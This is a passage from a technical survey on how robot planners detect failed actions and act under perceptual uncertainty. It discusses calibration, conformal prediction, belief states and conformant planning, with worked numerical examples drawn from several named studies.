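The force data is therefore worth consulting if it raises p by more than 0.05. For Qwen2.5-VL, adding the data to the camera frames raised p from 0.31 to 0.51, which saves about 2 units, while consulting the data uses 0.5. For Llama 3.2, adding the data brought no improvement over frames alone, so consulting it would use 0.5 units and save none.

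### Which source should win?

A system with several sources of feedback needs a rule for conflicts between them, or the planner will have to improvise one. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) puts one in its planner's prompt: the planner must treat its past commands as attempts rather than facts, and trust the images if they contradict what it ordered. This prevents the planner from assuming that an apple is in the drawer just because it ordered the robot to put it there. But the rule doesn't settle a conflict between a camera and a gripper sensor.

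A rule can also apply to only one kind of question. Dong and colleagues had their VLM write lessons from its mistakes on 50 labelled recordings, and kept only those that corrected the mistakes that had prompted them. One lesson was to trust the robot's sensors about which of its two arms had moved, even if the images seemed to contradict them. The sensors have no such advantage in telling whether the gripper holds an apple or a tomato. With the lessons, the share of failures located within half a second rose from 71% to 77%.

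A fixed order of trust can still go wrong when the skill is reliable. In the opening example, the gripper's "empty" outweighed the camera's "held" because the robot had only an even chance of picking up the apple. With the same two reports and a better skill, the answer changes:

| How often the pick works | P(held) when the camera reports "held" and the gripper "empty" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 |
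| 80% | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.83 |

If the success rate is above about 79%, the robot probably has the apple even when the gripper reading indicates that it doesn't. Always acting on the gripper reading would then cause more needless retries than useful ones.

An engineer can measure the combination directly instead of assuming that the errors are independent. The engineer would record both reports after many picks, have a person label the true outcomes, and calculate the share of conflicts like this one in which the apple was in the gripper. If the skill works 80% of the time, this conflict would occur in about 15 of every 100 picks. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points would then take about 650 labelled picks, and the engineer would have to repeat the work after changing the camera, the gripper or the model.

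If the measured share is close to one half, the robot should not favor either source. It then needs evidence from a different view or sensor, such as a picture of the counter taken after the arm has moved away.

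## Can the robot act sensibly while unsure what is true?

The planner receives the same "done" verdict whether the detector gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.51. If the detector also passes on the probability, the robot can ask a person, look again or choose a plan that works either way, as well as move on or retry.

### Measuring how sure a detector is

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, tested an early version of this idea called KnowLoop. After each step, a VLM received a camera image and a description of the expected state, and answered whether the image matched it. They compared three measures of the VLM's confidence:

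- Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to its answer, such as "yes".
- Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when the answers are equally likely.
- Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes in its reply, as in "I am 80% certain".

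The test set had 142 labelled examples from five tasks, such as putting a sponge in a drawer, with 72 successes and 70 failures. LLaVA, an open model of the time, judged 57.5% of them correctly. The researchers discarded its answers, starting with the least certain, and tracked the accuracy of the rest. Averaged over all discard rates, accuracy was 65% whether they measured certainty by token probability or by entropy. Discarding answers at random would have left accuracy at about 57.5%, so both measures helped somewhat to identify wrong answers. They gave the same result because they rank answers in the same order when only two answers are possible.

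Discarding uncertain answers helped less with a better prompt. When LLaVA first had to describe how the objects were arranged, its average accuracy was 66%, and discarding uncertain answers raised it only to 68%. Using LLaVA's stated confidence didn't work. With the original prompt, it gave a usable percentage in only 46% of cases, and discarding the answers with the lowest percentages lowered the average accuracy.

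### Asking a person

On a real robot arm, KnowLoop accepted LLaVA's answer if its entropy was below 0.6 and otherwise asked a person whether the step had worked. With the formula above, the system would ask whenever the more likely answer had a probability below about 0.71. After a reported failure, the robot started again from the first step.

| Task | GPT-4V always trusted | LLaVA always trusted | KnowLoop | Checks answered by a person |
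|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sponge on a notebook | 10% | 30% | 70% | 28% |
| Put a smartphone in a drawer | 20% | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| Open a drawer | 40% | 10% | 70% | 22% |

The first three columns of figures are task success rates. They are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per task, although the paper doesn't give the number.

The improvement is large, but people answered about a quarter of the checks. Zheng and colleagues compared KnowLoop only with robots that always trusted the VLM, not with a robot that asked people just as often but at random moments, or one that asked every time.

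Their figures allow a rough estimate of what random questions would have achieved. If a person answers a share h of the checks, and is always right (which real people aren't), then

share of correct verdicts = h + (1 − h) × accuracy of the accepted VLM verdicts

With random questions, the accepted verdicts would be as accurate as LLaVA's verdicts in general.

| Task | LLaVA alone | Random questions (estimate) | KnowLoop |
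|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 58% | 69% | 84% |
| Smartphone | 58% | 71% | 87% |
| Drawer | 26% | 42% | 81% |

By this estimate, human labour alone explains a little under half of the gain in correct verdicts on the first two tasks and about 30% on the third. The rest would come from asking for help at the right moments, but it is suspiciously large. On the drawer task, the correct verdicts that KnowLoop accepted from LLaVA made up 59% of all checks. LLaVA alone was right in only 26% of checks, and filtering its verdicts can't increase the number that are correct. The checks in the KnowLoop runs must therefore have been easier, or chance played a large part. The experiment shows that human help works, but not how much the entropy measure contributed.

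About one in five of the accepted verdicts was still wrong. A newer study, *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Failure Detection in Robotic Manipulation* (Chowdhury and Au, 2026), tested six VLMs on recordings of real robots, with a procedure that pauses the robot and hands the task to a person when the model is unsure. Chowdhury and Au conclude that a well-calibrated model can be a trustworthy partner.

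### When a probability can be taken at face value

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match actual success rates, so that attempts given an 80% chance of success succeed 80% of the time. Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error. They group attempts by predicted probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

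Suppose a detector gives 60 attempts a 0.9 probability of success, and 48 of them (80%) succeed. It gives another 40 attempts a probability of 0.2, and 10 of them (25%) succeed. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

RoboJev, the detector that outputs a success probability, had a calibration error of 0.032 on the SO-101 arm. The error was 0.148 on unfamiliar robots and in unfamiliar laboratories, and Chen warns against taking the probabilities at face value in those settings.

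Accurate probabilities matter for any rule about when to ask. If acting on a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as asking a question, the robot should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 10%, so it would accept a verdict with a probability of 0.95. If such verdicts are right only 80% of the time in a new kitchen, accepting one is on average twice as bad as asking, and the robot should have asked.

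A threshold also can't catch errors that come with high confidence, such as those that Saurabh and colleagues found in GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The robot's controller can have the same problem. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a VLA can keep outputting confident actions after a missed grasp, because it learned to imitate movements rather than to predict whether they would work. The paper proposes training the VLA on outcomes as well, so that its confidence is higher in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same task. *VLAConf* (2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and estimates the chance of success from the VLA's internal features.

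### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and it doesn't need calibrated probabilities to do this. If the set holds one answer, the robot can act on it. If it holds both possible answers, the robot asks or looks again.

To set this up for the apple task, an engineer could record 19 attempts to put an apple in the drawer, label each outcome, and note the probability that the detector gave to the wrong answer each time. The engineer then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. With n recordings and an allowed error rate ε, the cutoff is the number at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 19 recordings and ε = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th number is 0.70, the set should include every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

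| Detector's output | Set of answers | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Success 0.85, failure 0.15 | Success | Moves on |
| Success 0.60, failure 0.40 | Success, failure | Asks or looks again |
| Success 0.10, failure 0.90 | Failure | Retries |

The guarantee assumes that new attempts come from the same distribution as the recordings. If the engineer made the recordings in daylight, the guarantee doesn't cover the kitchen at night, and nothing in the output would show this.

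The 90% is also an average over all attempts, including those where the robot asks. Suppose the set holds both answers in 60 of 100 attempts, so it can't be wrong in those. All ten permitted errors could then occur in the other 40, and the robot would be wrong in 25% of the attempts where it acts without asking. An engineer who mainly wants to prevent false successes can use only failed attempts as the recordings, and the guarantee then limits the false-success rate, a, to 10%.

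The risk of error adds up over a task. Keeping the total risk over six checks to 10% would require an error rate of at most one in 60 per check, and setting the cutoff for that rate would require at least 59 recordings.

With an overconfident detector, the method makes the robot ask constantly. Suppose a detector always gives its verdict a probability of 0.97 but is right only 77% of the time. In the other 23% of the recordings, the right answer has a probability of only 0.03. To reach 90% coverage, the set must therefore include every answer with a probability of at least 0.03. Both answers always meet that threshold, so the robot has to ask after every step.

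### Applying the method to perception

Robotics researchers have often applied conformal prediction to the choice of the next step. *CoFineLLM* (2025), for instance, trains a planner to produce smaller sets of options so that it needs a person less often. This use of conformal prediction doesn't help determine whether the last step worked.

Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, applied it to what a robot sees. Their system scores each image with a lower bound on the probability that it has identified the objects correctly. If the score is too low, the robot looks again before planning. In driving tasks with a real ground robot and in a simulator, looking again and extra training on high-certainty data together reduced the variability of the results by up to 40% and raised task success by up to 5%.

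The bound is less reliable than it sounds because Bhatt and colleagues calculate, for each image, the error rate at which only one label remains in the set, while the standard guarantee applies to an error rate fixed in advance. If the robot keeps looking until an image passes, a wrong label also has more chances to pass, as happens when a robot polls a success detector repeatedly.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to whole missions. The robot builds a labelled map as it moves and plans paths that stay a set distance from each type of object. The user chooses how often missions must succeed, and the method needs no model of the sensors' errors. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) uses conformal prediction to find a requested object. In one version, the system selects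 the parts of the image that might show the object, and the robot checks them until it finds the right one. A kitchen robot asked for an apple could use this method when it might confuse the apple with a red ball.

### Keeping several possibilities open

The planner can also continue without settling what is true by keeping a belief state, which is a list of possible situations with a probability for each. The idea comes from partially observable Markov decision processes, a mathematical model of choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) describes language-model planners in these terms.

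After an action a and an observation o, the new probability of a situation s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts how the action may have changed the situation. The first factor adjusts this prediction for how well each situation explains the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the probability that the robot is holding the apple is 0.90, and the apple falls out on one in ten trips to the drawer. When the robot arrives, the probability has fallen to 0.81, even before it takes another picture. A planner that had recorded "apple held" as a fact would have no reason to change it. If the camera model from the earlier two-source example now reports "held", the probability rises to 0.91.

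In the full mathematical model, the value of an action includes the chance that its result will improve later choices. Opening the drawer to look inside can therefore be worthwhile even though it doesn't move the apple. Finding the best plan this way takes a lot of computation, because just 20 yes-or-no facts allow about a million situations.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) uses a simpler rule, in which the robot plans with the facts that are certain enough and gathers information about the rest. Calibration still matters because the guarantee in the paper's convergence theorem weakens as calibration error grows. With a certainty threshold of 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the remaining uncertainty falls below 0.13 if the calibration error is 0.03, but only below 0.25 if the error is 0.15.

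### A plan that works either way

In September 2026, Azran and colleagues presented RoVLaP, which plans over a belief state built from camera images. They tested it in simulated homes with GPT-4.1 as the VLM. It makes a plan in five steps:

1. The system asks the VLM a separate question about each fact, such as "Is the cabinet currently open?" The VLM can answer yes, no or unknown.
2. If "unknown" is the likeliest answer, the picture doesn't change the system's estimate. Otherwise, the probability of "yes" is divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
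3. The system combines the result with earlier pictures by multiplying the odds.
4. It lists the most likely combinations of facts, leaving out impossible ones, until their total probability reaches a threshold.
5. A planning program looks for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every situation on the list. This is called a conformant plan.

Suppose the probability that the kitchen robot is holding the apple is 0.7 and the probability that the drawer is open is 0.9. If the two facts are independent, the two most likely situations are "held, open" (0.63) and "not held, open" (0.27). Their combined probability is 0.90, which is above a threshold of 0.85, so the plan only has to cover these two situations. It has to work whether or not the robot is holding the apple, but it doesn't have to work if the drawer is closed.

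In one of the simulated tasks, the robot has to put a hardback book on a shelf. At the start, an object near the gripper makes it look as if the robot is already holding the book. A system that accepts the VLM's likeliest answer goes to the shelf and tries to place a book it doesn't have. RoVLaP's plan covers both possibilities:

| Action | If the robot is holding the book | If the gripper is empty |
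|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelf | The book comes along | The robot arrives with nothing |
| Place the book on the shelf | The book is on the shelf | Nothing changes |
| Go to the book | The robot is at the shelf | The robot is where the book lies |
| Grasp the book | The robot takes the book off the shelf | The robot picks up the book |
| Go to the shelf | The book comes along | The book comes along |
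| Place the book on the shelf | The book is on the shelf | The book is on the shelf |

The plan printed in the paper leaves out both trips to the shelf. The table includes them because the paper's rules let the robot place an object only when the shelf is within reach.

The plan works because placing a book that the robot isn't holding has no effect in this simulator. After the first placement, the robot isn't holding the book in either case, so it can then grasp the book. If the robot was holding the book at the start, the last four actions are unnecessary. The robot could skip them if it checked its gripper, but a conformant plan has no "if" steps.

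RoVLaP takes a new picture after each action and updates its probabilities. It makes a new plan if the next action might not be possible in one of the listed situations, or if the list's total probability falls below the threshold. One odd picture is often not enough to trigger a new plan, so the robot avoids replanning constantly.

An earlier version, *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026), adds that the simpler system often misreads the hardback scene without its object detection. The example therefore explains the method well but doesn't show how often a complete system would make this mistake.

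### How well RoVLaP worked

The table shows the share of tasks completed. Harder tasks need more actions.

| Tasks | VLM chooses the actions | Planner uses the VLM's likeliest facts | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20% | 40% | 87% |
| Medium | 7% | 21% | 57% |
| Hard | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The percentages are consistent with only 15, 14 and 9 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, but RoVLaP's advantage over both alternatives is large. RoVLaP also needed about two plans per task, compared with 4 to 10 for the system that used the most likely facts.

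Plans that work either way explain only part of this advantage. On simple tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the system that used the most likely facts. But both systems' first plans were valid 50% of the time on medium tasks and 22% on hard ones. The advantage on those tasks must have come later, perhaps from combining several pictures or from better decisions about when to replan, but the results don't separate these effects.

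Azran and colleagues also prove that repeated pictures of an unchanging scene eventually lead to a plan that works from the true situation. The proof assumes that whenever a fact is visible, the VLM gives the correct answer a probability at least γ higher than the wrong one. If each of F facts is visible in at least a share ρ of the pictures and the threshold is θ, the number of pictures needed is at most about

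ln(F/θ) / (ρ × ln[(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)])

With 20 facts, each visible in half of the pictures, a threshold of 0.9 and γ = 0.2, this gives 16 pictures.

The assumption rules out correlated errors. If several pictures share a misleading view, multiplying the odds raises the planner's confidence in something false, as in the earlier example of the blocked camera.

### Acting to find out

A robot can also act just to get information. If the gripper sensor has read "empty" after every pick, the robot could close its fingers on the drawer handle. If the sensor still reads "empty", it is probably faulty.

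Fang and Ke built a planner called InfoSeeker that does this routinely. Before each plan, a prompt tells the language model to choose actions that test its assumptions. The robot carries them out, the model summarises the results, and only then does it plan the task. They tested it in text-based simulations with hidden complications, using Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Hidden complication | Best of four other planners | InfoSeeker |
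|---|---|---|
| A robot arm always lands a fixed distance off target | 6% | 80% |
| A mobile robot moves in the opposite direction | 18% | 46% |
| The paint container may be dirty | 60% | 80% |
| Paint tubes may have the wrong labels | 6% | 14% |
| Unknown storage contents, one stack of blocks | 22% | 62% |
| Unknown storage contents, several stacks | 36% | 34% |

The 74-point improvement in the paper's abstract matches the first row. With GPT-4o, the gain on that task was only 10 points, from 12% to 22%. On the several-stacks task, GPT-4o did much worse with InfoSeeker (26%) than with the best alternative (50%).

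Warning the other planners about possible complications helped little, raising their best success rate on the single-stack task from 22% to 28%. Even with its extra actions, InfoSeeker was fast enough to complete that task in 98% of trials with a one-minute limit, compared with 62% for the best alternative.

A test action helps only if its result is reliable. InfoSeeker could correct the arm because it could measure where the arm had actually gone. Even when the result is reliable, the planner can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Fang and Ke report that the summaries were sometimes misleading or irrelevant.

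### Discarding facts that the robot can't judge reliably

If the robot repeatedly misjudges whether a drawer is open, it may do better to stop using that judgment. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes ReSYNC, a system that does something similar while it learns from failures in simulation. When a skill fails, the robot learns a recovery skill, such as pulling the drawer open. It also learns predicates, small programs that check whether a fact such as "the drawer is open" is true, so that it can plan around the problem next time.

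The system first checks each new predicate on recordings set aside for testing. The predicate's output should change when a skill is expected to change the fact and stay the same otherwise, and the system discards predicates that do this poorly. It then picks from the remaining predicates one at a time, each time adding the one that most helps the planner reproduce successful plans with little searching, and stops when no further predicate helps.

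In a block-stacking task, Li and colleagues added 16% to 38% noise to the robot's initial predicates. ReSYNC replaced the unreliable predicates with newly learned ones, without a significant loss of performance.

Predicates can also become unreliable later. For example, after the robot learns to push blocks, it may knock a drawer into a position that was not in the training data for its "open" predicate. ReSYNC therefore retrains old predicates as the robot learns new skills. Without this retraining, success on new arrangements in the stacking task fell from 84% to 47%.

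This selection happens during training, so it can't correct a bad camera reading during a task. On the real robot, the most common failure was inserting a block in the wrong place because of perception errors.

### Computing time and needless questions

RoVLaP queries the VLM about every fact after every action, and the number of facts grows quickly with the number of objects. Ten objects give 90 possible facts of the form "A is on top of B". At RoboJev's speed of about 0.26 seconds per verdict, checking all 90 one after another would take about 23 seconds. Azran and colleagues suggest batching the queries or checking only the facts relevant to the task.

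The planning program can take even longer. In the worst case, the time needed to find a conformant plan grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The researchers left out several groups of tasks, regardless of how well RoVLaP performed on them, because the program sometimes never returned an answer. A robot in a real kitchen would have to give up on such a task or fall back on a simpler planner.

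Questions to people have a cost too, and each additional one tends to prevent fewer errors. Suppose a well-calibrated detector makes 100 checks:

| Confidence in the verdict | Number of checks | Expected errors | Errors prevented per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 25 | 3.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.98 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.02 |

If a wrong verdict is as bad as asking five questions, the robot should ask only about the first group. If it is as bad as asking ten, the robot should ask about the second group as well. It should ask about the third group only if a wrong verdict is worse than asking 50 questions, as it might be when the next step can't be undone.
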